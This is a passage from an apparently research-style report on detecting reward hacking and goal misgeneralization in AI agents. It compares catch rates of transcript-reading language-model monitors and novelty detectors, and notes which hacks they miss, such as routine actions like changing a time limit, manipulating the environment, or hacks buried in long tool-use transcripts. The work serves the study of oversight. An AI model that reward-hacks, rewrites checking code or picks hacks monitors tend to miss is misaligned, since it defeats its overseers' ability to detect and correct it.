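An alarm that checks only the task would probably catch a share of hacks little higher than its false-alarm rate, because models hack on ordinary tasks. An alarm that checks the answers could catch most of the crude hacks that exploit a learned reward, if it had features as informative as InfoRM's and reference data from before the exploit spread. It would probably catch a much smaller share of hacks made up of routine actions, such as changing a time limit.

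Results from language models that read transcripts support this ordering, although these models are not novelty detectors and were told to look for reward hacking. Quan and colleagues tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 examples. The best were right about 93% of the time and wrongly flagged 2–4% of honest examples. Among the models tested on every source, the four strongest caught almost all hacks that replace the checking code. Their catch rates were 25 to 28 percentage points lower on two datasets of agents that use tools over many steps, one of them TRACE, than on the other sources. They did worst on manipulation of the environment, getting 54–72% of examples right, though there were at most 43 such examples. The datasets differ in many ways, so the length and complexity of the transcripts may not fully explain the lower catch rates.

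Wang and colleagues go further and call classical anomaly detection, which relies on simple measures such as how often an agent visits a state, "inherently insufficient" for detecting reward hacking in large models. They recommend analysing meaning and hidden states instead. InfoRM's outlier test fits that recommendation.

### Estimates for goal misgeneralization

Brown and Young define goal misgeneralization as always involving out-of-distribution inputs. Even under this definition, a detector has to distinguish harmful changes from the many new situations in which the agent does the right thing.

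Current general-purpose detectors seem poor at catching these failures. In the video game CoinRun, none of them did better than asking for help at random, so for failures of that type there is little reason to expect a catch rate far above the false-alarm rate. This evidence comes mainly from one game, and other shifts may be much easier to detect. Novelty detection could potentially catch a far larger share, because a detector designed to track the changed feature can often detect the change.

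Methods that compare several rules consistent with the training data look more promising than methods that measure distance from that data. They still need the intended goal to be among the rules they compare, and the versions with guarantees also need unlabelled examples of the new situations.

Developers who can obtain such examples may do better to train on them, and the examples may not need to cover the whole range of new situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included some training levels with the cheese away from its usual spot, but always within a small region near the corner, and then tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training did badly for every size of region, but training that sought out high-regret levels prevented the failure in some cases.
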